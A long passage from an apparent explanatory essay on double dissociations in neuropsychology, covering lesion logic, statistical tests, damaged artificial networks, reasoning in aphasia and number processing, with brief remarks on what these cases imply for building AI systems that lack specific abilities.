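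The explanation that one task is simply harder fails when another patient has the opposite loss. People with a broken leg can throw but not run, and people with a broken arm can run but not throw, so difficulty alone can't explain both losses.

Memory research shows how much a patient with the opposite impairment can matter. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. This was consistent with the case of HM, who could not store new events after brain surgery but could still repeat six digits. The theory was challenged by KF, a man with a severe head injury who could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet scored normally on a test of long-term learning. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice recalled telling the colleague who first described KF to him that this was "theoretically impossible". Researchers came to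 favour models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

### The short proof

Suppose that a single quantity, such as the amount of working brain tissue, determines how well people do on both faces and names, and that more of it never lowers either score.

1. Ben scores higher than Carla on names (93 against 35), so he must have more of the quantity than she does.
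2. Carla scores higher than Ben on faces (91 against 30), so she must have more of it than he does.
3. Both statements cannot be true, so no single quantity of this kind produced the scores.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove the same result in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* for experiments on visual awareness, which compare two conditions instead of two patients. The result holds no matter how steeply or unevenly the scores rise with the quantity. It assumes that the quantity affects both people's scores in the same way, which might be false if Carla had always been a poor reader, and that the differences are too large to be measurement error. Both tasks can still share an influence, such as the general factor, as long as something else also affects the scores.

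The proof works only if each patient outscores the other on one of the two tasks. If the patients merely differ in which task they do better on, they may have lost different amounts of the same resource. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) shows this with two hypothetical patients, one who has lost 25% of a resource and one who has lost 70%. The table follows that example, with invented scores.

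| Invented patient | Resource left | Task that declines steadily | Task that holds up, then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 75% | 75 | 97 |
| Emil | 30% | 30 | 8 |

Emil has lost more of the one resource than Dora has, and she beats him on both tasks. Their scores still look like a double dissociation because Dora does better on the second task than on the first, while Emil does better on the first.

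### What the proof leaves open

A person can lose the ability to do either of two tasks while keeping the other, even if the tasks use almost all the same components, because each also needs one small component of its own. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, shows this with the example of food allergies. Some people are allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and others are allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might wrongly conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

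Either of two tasks can be impaired without the other, even if they share every component. Blisters may leave one athlete able to put the shot but not throw the javelin, and another able to throw the javelin but not put the shot, because the two events press on different parts of the same hand. Back-up strategies can also produce this pattern. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the right hand and the legs. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write properly, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

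A double dissociation can occur even when there are no separate components. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. It would make little sense to conclude that people have one visual system for 9 degrees and another for 15.

Chater and Ganis tried the inference on a system whose structure they knew, a small electronic circuit of the kind that stores a single bit in a computer. The circuit can either repeat each incoming signal or hold on to an earlier one. One half lets signals in, the other half stores them, and both tasks use both halves. When Chater and Ganis damaged the circuit in every way they could, five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and 16 abolished both. From these results alone, a neuropsychologist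 might well have proposed separate modules for repeating and holding.

### Double dissociations in artificial networks

Two patients with reading disorders, CAV and PW, had opposite difficulties. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced the same kind of opposite difficulties in one artificial network that had no part reserved for either type of word.

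The network computed a word's meaning in two stages. One set of connections produced a rough meaning from the letters, and a loop of further connections then refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they gained more from the loop, and abstract words depended more on the first stage. According to Davies, removing 20% of the first-stage connections severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the loop's connections harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. These were tendencies, since random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit.

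Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks the dispute over this result is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different things, so whether they are modules depends on the definition, and he would rather researchers stopped using the word. Plaut's result still counts against the usual inference, because a neuropsychologist who inferred one part for concrete words and another for abstract words would be wrong about what the network's parts do.

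Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in simpler networks. Each network had to copy strings of eight digits, each 0 or 1, but flip the last three digits when the first four were all the same. This gave 224 strings that followed the main rule and 32 exceptions. A typical network had 16 internal units, about twice as many as it needed. The table shows some of the strongest effects of damaging it.

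| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one internal unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different internal unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling all connections equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The first four rows contain two double dissociations, although nobody had built separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. But Bullinaria and Chater did not think this discredited the evidence from patients. The network was so small that a few units and connections strongly influenced the output without doing any identifiable job. The results also depended heavily on the task, and with a different kind of rule, they found far fewer dissociations than chance would produce. Damage spread evenly across the network never produced a double dissociation.

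Bullinaria's later work supports these doubts. In a network with 30 internal units, there were many single connections whose removal made performance fluctuate wildly. With 100 units, there were very few. As networks grew and spread their processing more widely, the double dissociations always turned into single ones, in which items that followed the rule survived damage better than exceptions. Avoiding misleading results required tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units.

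Item frequency matters as well as network size. Frequent items survive damage better than rare ones, so an exception that came up often enough in training could outlast a regular item that seldom did. Bullinaria found that the opposing effects of frequency and regularity could produce strong double dissociations between common exceptions and rare regular items, even in a large network without modules.

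Random damage to a large network can also hide a real separation between modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. Extensive random damage would almost always hit both the multiplication and division units, so a researcher could easily miss that they were separate modules. This may be less of a problem in brains if cells that do similar work lie close together, because a stroke can then destroy one group and leave another intact.

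### When undamaged parts change their behaviour

The subtractivity assumption is that undamaged parts go on working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably not true in general. If the parts of a system constantly influence one another, losing one changes what the others receive, and therefore what they do.

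In one of Farah's examples, patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but know about as much as before about tools and furniture. Farah offers an alternative to the obvious explanation that a separate store of knowledge about living things was damaged. On her account, no part of the brain is reserved for living or non-living things, but people know living things largely by how they look. Damage to visual knowledge therefore affects animals more than tools, and it also weakens non-visual knowledge about animals, which depends on support from visual knowledge. Farah makes similar arguments about shifting visual attention and consciously recognising faces, and in all three cases she finds the explanation more plausible without the locality assumption.

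The commentary *Local representations without the locality assumption* accepted Farah's objection to the locality assumption but denied that the objection forces anyone to adopt models in which knowledge is spread across a whole network. It added that many neuropsychologists already worked without the assumption. In *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997), Farah replied that she had claimed only that modularity does not always hold, but critics had taken her to mean that it never does.

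The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the assumption as Davies states it allows for some change in the rest of the system. Undamaged components work as before only as far as the damaged one allows, and patients may use intact components in new ways. How much the rest of the system changes in a given case remains open, and the answer affects how a patient's scores should be interpreted. The same difficulty arises with ablation, which means switching off part of an artificial network, because the remaining parts may then receive signals unlike any in training.

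### How unusual is the gap?

Suppose a patient scores 3 standard deviations below the healthy average on test A and 1 below on test B. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Whether the patient's gap of 2 standard deviations is unusual depends on how strongly healthy people's scores on the two tests correlate.

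Statisticians express this as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when scores on one test are no help in predicting scores on the other and 1 when they match perfectly. If both scores are in standard deviations, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*r*). Dividing the patient's gap by that figure shows how unusual the gap is. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

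| Correlation between A and B | Standard deviation of the difference | Patient's gap in those units | Healthy people with a gap at least this large in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.4 | About 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 3.2 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The same two scores are unremarkable in one case and very strange in the other.

Bates and colleagues show how much the definition of a dissociation matters, using data from 157 patients at a hospital in Rome. The patients named objects and actions, two skills that other researchers had reported as doubly dissociated. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.84. If the skills had been unrelated, nine or ten patients should have scored at least one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other, but none did. When Bates and colleagues took the correlation into account and looked for the most unusual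 10% of combinations, they found ten patients. Three of the ten were above average on both tests or below average on both, and many clinicians would not call that a dissociation. Bates and colleagues say that no definition is right for every purpose without outside evidence, such as where the patients' lesions are.

Unreliability lowers the correlation between two tests, so a fixed cut-off can produce more apparent dissociations between unreliable tests than between reliable ones.

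The calculation also treats the healthy average and spread as known exactly, but researchers may have tested only ten healthy people. John Crawford and David Howell published a test in 1998 that allows for this. It divides the patient's distance from the control average by *s*√(1 + 1/*n*), where *s* is the controls' standard deviation and *n* is their number, and compares the result with a *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. For a patient 2 standard deviations below average, the ordinary calculation implies that 2.3% of healthy people would score lower. Crawford and Howell's test gives about 4.4% with ten controls and about 7% with five. Related tests, including the one in Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria for classical dissociations, apply the same reasoning to the gap between two scores.

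Bates and colleagues see a drawback in comparing patients with healthy people. If healthy people score close to 100% on both tests, their results tell us almost nothing about how the tests work at lower levels of performance. A large group of patients tells us more about that, although their scores on the two tests may correlate partly because some patients have more severe injuries than others. The first comparison shows whether a gap between the two scores would be unusual in a healthy person, and the second shows whether it is unusual among people with brain damage.

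None of these tests corrects for how researchers found the patient. If two abilities always fail together, and a clinic tests 1,000 patients and flags any gap that would arise by chance 5% of the time, it should flag about 50 patients, roughly 25 in each direction. Researchers could report any two from opposite groups as a double dissociation. Retesting them would show that some of the gaps were chance measurement errors, but readers would still need to know about the other 950 patients.

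Davies describes an experiment that shows the problem in an artificial network. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) trained a network on plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1% of the connections from each. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of its original level while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed the reverse. Together these copies make a double dissociation, but the researchers found it only by looking through thousands of copies. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve.

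### The best explanation, not a proof

Davies agrees with critics that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate modules, but he thinks neuropsychologists never relied on the rule that it does. He argues that no science deduces its theories from its data, and that nobody publishes papers making the same complaint about reaction times. Neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, judging each candidate by how probable it is and how much it would explain. When theories were diagrams of boxes and arrows, separate components were often the only serious candidate, but artificial networks have since added others.

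This is a good account of how the inference should work, but it slightly understates how much earlier researchers claimed for double dissociations. Teuber wrote of conclusive proof, and Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper whose authors expected double dissociations to yield "a taxonomy of functional subsystems".

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, set a stricter standard. He asked which questions about the mind's organisation patient data could settle whatever the true answer was, and under what assumptions. Davies replies that the data need only shift the balance between competing theories. He uses Bayes' theorem to show how:

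odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with two routes ÷ chance of the evidence with one route)

Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's results to estimate the chance of a double dissociation with one route at about 1.3 in a million, which is roughly the chance that two damaged copies picked at random would form one. Suppose that two damaged copies of a two-route network would form one in 1 of every 10,000 pairs, a figure invented for illustration. A double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 75. If the odds had been 1,000 to 1 against, they would still be about 13 to 1 against. The shift would be smaller if researchers had searched many patients for a suitable pair, because a long search makes finding one more likely under either theory.

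Research on reading aloud gives a real example. One patient, KT, read every regular word and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular ones. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart and colleagues explain this with two routes, one that looks up known words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. In a rival model, one route goes through a word's meaning, and the other goes straight from spelling to sound and can learn irregular words too. People vary in how much they depend on meaning to read irregular words, so the same damage can affect them differently. This would explain why patients who lose the meanings of words often, but not always, misread irregular ones. Coltheart complains that appealing to differences before the injury makes the theory impossible to test. Both sides now accept two routes but disagree about what the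 routes do, and the evidence from KT and WB is not enough to settle that.

Brain scans can strengthen the evidence. Davies argues that a double dissociation is more convincing when the two patients have damage in different parts of the brain. Teuber's original definition required this, but later ones dropped the requirement.

### Explaining a mind and showing what is possible

Most of these objections concern what a patient reveals about how the mind is organised. The developer of a restricted design needs to know only that one ability can be missing while others are spared. One patient is enough to show this, even if the lost and spared abilities share most of their mechanisms or the patient reaches a normal score by a different method.

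The developer doesn't need a patient with the opposite loss. A system that knows biology but not virology would be useful whether or not anyone could build one that knows virology but no other biology. But the evidence does have to show the same loss the developer wants. People who can walk but not run do not show that anyone could run but not walk. Similarly, patients who could still persuade others but had lost the ability to do engineering would not show that someone could lose persuasion and keep engineering, which is what some designs require.

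A developer also has to produce a specific profile reliably, whereas a neuropsychologist can learn from a patient whose injury may never occur again. Plunkett and Bandelow's random damage produced the rarer verb pattern once in 13,720 attempts. A developer could keep that copy and discard the others, but would still have to find out what else it had lost. Plunkett and Bandelow's main tests covered only regular and irregular nouns and verbs, and a general-purpose AI system has far more abilities to check.

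## Whether reasoning survives the loss of language

People learn most of what they know about history, law or chemistry through language, and many describe thinking as a kind of silent talk. If losing any one ability would impair the rest of the mind, losing language should. The New York Times (2024) recounts that Plato called thought a silent conversation of the soul with itself, and that the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that where language is severely impaired "there will be severe deficit of thought". Studying people with severe aphasia can test that prediction.

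### Arithmetic without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men in their fifties, identified as S.A., S.O. and P.R. An infection had damaged large areas on the left side of S.A.'s brain, and strokes had caused similar damage in the other two. All three had severe agrammatic aphasia, meaning they had lost most of their grammar. None could put together a new sentence. Each man was shown 60 pictures to name aloud, and the three named only one in total.

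To test their understanding of grammar, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". Both contain the same words, so the reader needs grammar to work out who died. Similarly, the sums 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers, and someone who ignores their order will get one of them wrong. Brackets resemble a clause inside a sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but a person who ignores the brackets and works from left to right will get 24.

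| Task | Maximum | Expected from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a spoken word to a picture | 66 | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Matching a written reversible sentence to a picture | 100 | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions | 40 | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions | 40 | – | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums in which ignoring the brackets gives a wrong answer | 64 | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

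The men made 52 mistakes on the bracket sums, but only seven came from working left to right. The rest were presumably slips in the arithmetic. They could also multiply by 13, 15 and 18, whose tables few people learn by heart, with at least 32 of 36 answers correct. In another task, they had to write a number between two whole numbers and then keep increasing it without reaching the upper number. S.O. went from 2.9 to 2.99 and 2.995, raised the last digit for a while, then went back to adding decimal places.

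They probably did not use number words for any of this. S.O. could write the correct word for only 14% of the quantities he saw, but he always wrote the correct digits. P.R. could say how many counters were on the table only by counting up from one, and he could not name zero, which is not in the counting sequence.

Some of this sparing is less complete than the paper's title implies. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, but he got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. Varley and colleagues give no scores from healthy people, so it is hard to know whether the men's arithmetic was normal or just much better than their grammar. S.O. also correctly judged whether 35 of 40 written sentences were grammatical, so he had kept some knowledge of grammar. Even so, a man who gets all 40 reversible subtractions right but cannot tell from a sentence who killed whom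 is not doing the subtractions by translating them into sentences and analysing those.

Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Language and mathematics may each have their own mechanism for handling structure, or they may share one that is still intact in these men but can now be used only for mathematics. The men's scores are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, the men lost the connection between language and the shared mechanism, but still have the mechanism itself and use it for arithmetic.

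### Causes and other people's beliefs

S.A., a retired police officer who could not identify the meaning of verbs, had taken part in an earlier study, which Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal published in 2000. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, describes its tasks. In one, which had 15 items, S.A. saw a picture of an event, such as a car that had hit a tree, and pointed to the likely cause from among three more pictures, for example an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on Picture Arrangement, a standard intelligence subtest in which a person orders drawings to tell a story.

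Theory of mind is hard to test in someone who understands so little language, because he has to understand the question. The researchers first had S.A. guess how many balls were in a bag while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". Then he counted the balls next to a card with the word "really". After this training they showed him objects such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think was inside and what was really inside. He made some errors but scored well above chance. A second man, M.R., later got five out of five on similar questions. If each question had two plausible answers, someone guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. M.R. also reached the 64th percentile in reasoning about causes.

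Results from a third patient, P.H., make it less likely that the cards just taught a rule of answering with whatever the container normally holds whenever the thought bubble appears. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006), by Ian Apperly and colleagues, reports that P.H., whose grammar was about as badly impaired, was almost perfect on questions about what someone falsely believes. He also managed second-order questions, about what one person thinks another person believes, which a simple rule about containers could not answer. P.H. had lost constructions such as "she thinks that he left", which some psychologists believe children need in order to understand beliefs.

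Adams describes another test that needed no questions. A patient called S.T. played a game on a three-by-three grid, in which one player has to show the other where to put a token only by moving their own. S.T. succeeded 80% of the time when sending the message and 79% when receiving it.

In *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, Bánréti, Hoffmann and Vincze (2016) studied the same constructions in Hungarian speakers by showing them photographs and asking what someone in the picture might be thinking or saying. Three people with Broca's aphasia never produced the expected kind of sentence ("He thinks that ..."). Instead, they spoke as if they were the person in the photograph, in short first-person remarks that fitted the scene. People with moderate Alzheimer's disease produced mostly well-formed sentences, but they often attributed thoughts that had nothing to do with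 the picture. Alzheimer's disease damages so much of the brain that this half of the double dissociation means little by itself. The aphasia half is more interesting because it shows patients using their grasp of other minds to compensate for a gap in their grammar.

The patients in this research are few, and there are fewer of them than there are papers. S.A., a police officer from the north of England, appears in the 2000 study, the 2005 study and two later ones, and P.R. appears in two of those four. Much of what researchers say about thought without language depends on S.A. and perhaps half a dozen other people.

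### The case that language is for communication

In *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016), Evelina Fedorenko and Varley combine these cases with brain scans. They point out that people with global aphasia, who can hardly produce or understand language in any form, can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about another person's thoughts, appreciate music and find their way around. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that if a kind of thinking requires language, people without language should be unable to do it, and the brain's language areas should be active whenever anyone does it.

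Fedorenko and colleagues define the brain's language areas by what they do. A network on the left side of the brain responds to sentences whether a person hears, reads or signs them, and is also active when people speak or write. It responds to both word meanings and grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this network shows little activity while healthy people do arithmetic, work through logical arguments, read computer code or consider what somebody else believes. Other areas become active instead, some of them very close to the language network. They add that the opposite dissociation also occurs, since some people with brain damage reason badly but have full command of language.

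Language areas do respond during some nonverbal tasks. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that these areas were active when healthy people interpreted events shown in pictures, but that S.A. and P.R., whose language areas are largely destroyed, could still understand such events. A scan can show that an area takes part in a task, but showing whether the task can be done without that area requires testing patients who have lost it. Varley and colleagues made the same point about arithmetic, because several scanning studies had found language areas active during calculation.

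Much of the 2024 paper is about the design of languages. Frequent words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to be close in a sentence, which makes sentences easier to say and to follow. Chomsky had cited ambiguity as evidence that language is badly designed for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful to speakers, who can reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. This is a good argument about what shaped language, but it has little bearing on whether reasoning is separable from language. A tool that is excellent for communication could also be useful for thinking, and they accept that the two proposals are compatible.

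Watumull rejects this framing in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts, whereas Fedorenko and colleagues suppose that it only expresses them. To explain S.A.'s case, a defender of this view would probably have to say that the part of his language that creates thoughts survived and only its links to words and sentences were cut, much like Varley and colleagues' second explanation. No patient could then count against the claim, since anyone who still thinks would by definition still have language.

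### Patients who reason badly

Unlike S.A., most people with aphasia have difficulties beyond language. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (Gainotti, 2021) reviews decades of research in which groups of aphasic patients did poorly on tasks that need no speech, such as sorting objects, completing visual patterns or colouring drawings of familiar things. Gainotti and co-workers suspected that patients did poorly because they had lost word meanings, and that losing the sounds of words mattered much less.

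Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, tested the idea on large groups of patients who had each had a single stroke on the left side of the brain. In the first comparison, 37 patients with aphasia and 23 without took three tests. Picture Arrangement demands the most reasoning of the three. In Picture Completion, people point to what is missing from a drawing, and in the third test they match photographs of unfamiliar faces.

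| Test | Patients with aphasia | Patients without aphasia | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Arrangement | 35% | 61% | Yes |
| Picture Completion | 49% | 69% | No |
| Face matching | 81% | 84% | No |

The adjustment accounted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage. Adjusting for size was necessary because the damaged area was on average more than four times as large in the patients with aphasia.

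Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia is associated with poor reasoning in particular, but their figures support this less strongly than they appear to. The gap between the groups was 26 points on Picture Arrangement, the reasoning test, and almost 20 on Picture Completion. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two gaps differ. By published age norms, five of the 37 aphasic patients were clearly impaired on Picture Arrangement and seven on Picture Completion.

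Their second comparison is more convincing. It used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people are told whether each card they sort is correct or incorrect, and must work out the sorting rule and notice when it changes. The 35 patients without aphasia found an average of 4.4 of the six rules, and the 46 with aphasia found 2.6. Scores correlated with how well patients understood speech (0.46), but not with any of the other language measures, such as fluency or naming. Seven people with Wernicke's aphasia or a similar disorder did worst. People with these disorders understand little of what they hear, and their own speech is fluent but conveys little. None of the seven found more than one rule, although six sorted the cards well enough to show that they understood the task.

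To explain this, Baldo and colleagues suggest that people reason partly by talking to themselves. Healthy volunteers get worse at reasoning problems when they have to repeat nonsense syllables, and much less so when they tap a rhythm. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who had a stroke on the left side of the brain, recalled "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head" and said that she could still think in pictures. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports slow, deliberate reasoning, but they do not claim that reasoning is impossible without it.

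### How much language the spared patients had left

Both groups of researchers used the Picture Arrangement test, and S.A. did better on it than most healthy people, while Baldo and colleagues' aphasic patients did badly. Baldo and colleagues attribute this to "severe aphasia" having meant two different things. S.A., S.O. and P.R. had lost grammar, but each could match at least nine words out of ten to the right picture, and such patients may still have enough inner speech to reason with. Baldo and colleagues' own agrammatic patients often did well too. The researchers argue that the real test is people who have lost the meanings of words. They searched their records for such people who reasoned well and found none in the card-sorting data and one in the Picture Arrangement data, a person with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 70%. They call this score moderately impaired, though it is above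 the average for their patients without aphasia.

There is hardly any dispute left about grammar, but the role of words is still an open question. Baldo and colleagues agree that people can reason without grammar, and Varley and Siegal (2002), in *Words, grammar, and number concepts*, themselves proposed that whatever power language adds to thought lies in its words.

More recent evidence that reasoning can survive the loss of language does not settle the question. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of Thought is not Language*, gave two people with global aphasia a task in which they saw one list of numbers turn into another (1 4 7 into 7 4 1, for instance) and had to work out the rule. G.S., aged 50, did better than a comparison group of 40 people whose average age was 55. S.A., the patient discussed earlier, did about as well as the group at age 78, 33 years after his illness.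 Both were also above average for their ages at completing abstract visual patterns, scoring 26 and 25 out of 30.

These results are impressive for people with such extensive damage, but both patients kept some language, and neither is the kind of patient Baldo and colleagues asked for. G.S. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to their pictures and could name 47 of 60 pictures in speech or writing, which is a lot of language for someone with "global" aphasia. S.A. could name almost nothing but still matched 51 of the 66 words.

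Such a patient may be almost impossible to test. Baldo and colleagues say they could not have explained a theory-of-mind task to their most severely affected patients. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since someone who cannot match the word "axe" to a picture may have lost the word or may no longer know what an axe is. S.A. and G.S. scored 49 and 50 out of 52 when Kean and colleagues asked them to match pictures by meaning, so their knowledge of things was intact. If the patients with Wernicke's aphasia had lost some of that knowledge, the loss could explain both their poor comprehension and their poor reasoning, even if inner speech played no role.

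Fedorenko and colleagues have a simpler explanation for patients who lose both language and reasoning. They propose that a large stroke damages both the language network and the neighbouring areas that support reasoning. Baldo and colleagues concede that distinct but overlapping networks could produce their results. Several other findings fit this explanation. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports that some people with a severe loss of names had trouble grouping objects by one feature, such as colour, but others did not. If missing words caused the trouble, all of them should have struggled, so the more likely cause is damage to areas that control attention and choice. P.H., who did so well on false-belief tests, did very badly on card sorting, with the same language ability on both occasions.

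Trouble with calculation in aphasia may also have causes other than the loss of language. Calculation often fails in logopenic progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease that mainly affects finding words and repeating sentences. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of 14 patients with 28 healthy people, in which the patients' difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for language scores. *Beyond language*, the report of that comparison, links the difficulty to number processing in the parietal lobe, near the top and back of the brain. The type of aphasia also doesn't reliably predict how well a person handles numbers. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, four participants did well on most number tasks, while two people with Broca's aphasia, which is thought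 to leave number skills relatively intact, were severely impaired.

The influence might even run from reasoning to language. Adjei‐Nicol (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of a non‐linguistic cognitive intervention*, found that attention and non-verbal problem-solving appear to matter for how well people with global aphasia communicate. If the same is true of milder aphasia, good problem-solvers would score higher on language tests, and a correlation like Baldo and colleagues' would appear even if words didn't help people sort cards.

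The experiment with nonsense syllables has been harder for critics of Baldo and colleagues to explain away, since the volunteers had no brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that such effects cannot always be traced to the language network. Repeating syllables certainly occupies the areas that control speech, but they regard those areas as separate from language proper. The reply is fair, but silent speech may still help people keep track of a hard problem, which is most of what Baldo and colleagues claim. On balance, the patients show that a good deal of reasoning survives with no grammar and fewer words. Nobody has yet been able to show whether it would survive the loss of every word.

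### Reasoning that language helped to build

S.A. spoke normally for about 45 years before his illness. In that time he learned to count, went to school and did a job that largely involved working out who did what and why. Varley and colleagues limit their conclusion to the "mature cognitive system" and say that number words may be important when children first learn about numbers. The British Psychological Society's summary of the 2005 study pointed out that none of the men had been brain-damaged from birth, so the results leave open whether anyone could acquire mathematics without language.

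Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, whose case comes closer to answering that. She was born with a severe hearing loss that nobody treated until she was 32, and her family communicated with her by pointing and miming. With hearing aids and teaching, she learned many words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding." She scored in the average range or above on Picture Completion and on puzzles with blocks, but in the impaired range on Picture Arrangement every time she took it. In a test of visual patterns, she solved all the items that required only continuing a pattern, but 20% of those that required working out how several features were related.

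Chelsea's case is worth comparing with S.A.'s, although Baldo and colleagues do not do so. Both understood many words and had almost no grammar, and Chelsea could say far more than S.A. could. If reasoning depended on the language a person has at the time, she should have done at least as well as he did on Picture Arrangement, but he scored at the 84th percentile and she was impaired. The obvious difference is that he had grown up with language and she had not.

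Chelsea had also grown up without school, and that may matter just as much. Baldo and colleagues doubt it, because a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores, and because her parents, who left school after the sixth and ninth grades, did normally on the same tests. But her parents still had years of schooling that she lacked. Fedorenko and colleagues are more hopeful about such cases, citing deaf people who spent years with little or no access to language and could still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of cause and effect, though some of these abilities came late. They attribute much of the harm to missing information, since a child who cannot follow conversation misses most of what other people could have told them.

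S.A. kept what he had learned through language, much as PS kept what she had learned by recognising faces. By analogy, an AI model might remain a good engineer after developers removed an ability it had used while learning engineering. That would be welcome, but the model might also retain dangerous things it had learned through the missing ability, and testing only for that ability would not reveal them.

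## How narrow a loss can be in number and face processing

Language is a broad ability that includes sounds, word meanings and grammar, and patients such as S.A. lost some of these and kept others. Number and face recognition look like smaller abilities, so they are a better test of how narrow a loss can be.

### Losing number and keeping the rest

To work out 47 × 6 on paper, a person has to understand number, read the digits, remember to carry the 4 from 42 and keep the columns straight. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, point out that people with damage to the right side of the brain often misplace the digits. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, describes a patient with Broca's aphasia who could hold few words in mind at once and was very poor at recalling the answers to simple sums, but excellent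 at deriving them from other sums. In Ardila and Rosselli's terms, these are secondary acalculias, because calculation fails for reasons other than a lost grasp of number.

The loss in a patient known as CG is much harder to explain in this way. Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after a stroke on the left side of the brain, CG could do almost nothing with numbers above four, though her language, memory and reasoning were largely intact. Trouble with memory or reading would make long sums harder, but it would hardly explain an inability to handle numbers as small as five.

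IH, a former banker, had almost the opposite pattern. He had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. *Why Semantic Dementia Drives You to the Dogs* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and Butterworth, 2002) reports that he could read "three" but not "tree", and "ten" but not "then". He had always liked gambling, and he kept betting on dog races late into his illness.

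| Task | IH | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming real objects | 0% | 100% |
| Matching names to pictures | 22% | 97% |
| Reading number words | 100% | 100% |
| Saying which of two numbers is larger | 100% | 100% |
| Single-digit sums | 89% | 98% |
| Written sums with several digits | 80% | 96% |
| Defining the arithmetical operations | 0% | 100% |
| Answering questions about numerical facts, personal and general | 5% | 100% |

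CG and IH took different tests, but the differences in their performance are so large that this hardly matters. Together, the two cases show a double dissociation between knowledge of numbers and most other knowledge.

The last two rows of the table show the limits of IH's spared ability. He could add, but he could not say what addition was, and he failed almost every question about numerical facts. He could still work with numbers, but most people would mean more than that by "knowing about numbers".

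IH's case is also relevant to reasoning without language. Baldo and colleagues' card-sorting records included nobody who had lost the meanings of words but could still reason well. In *Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline*, Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues (2005) report that IH found all six categories both times he took a similar test, despite severe difficulty with naming and comprehension. He still spoke fluently and grammatically, though his speech conveyed little, so he may have kept some inner speech. But his results make it less likely that people need normal knowledge of word meanings to work out a sorting rule.

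### The parts of arithmetic

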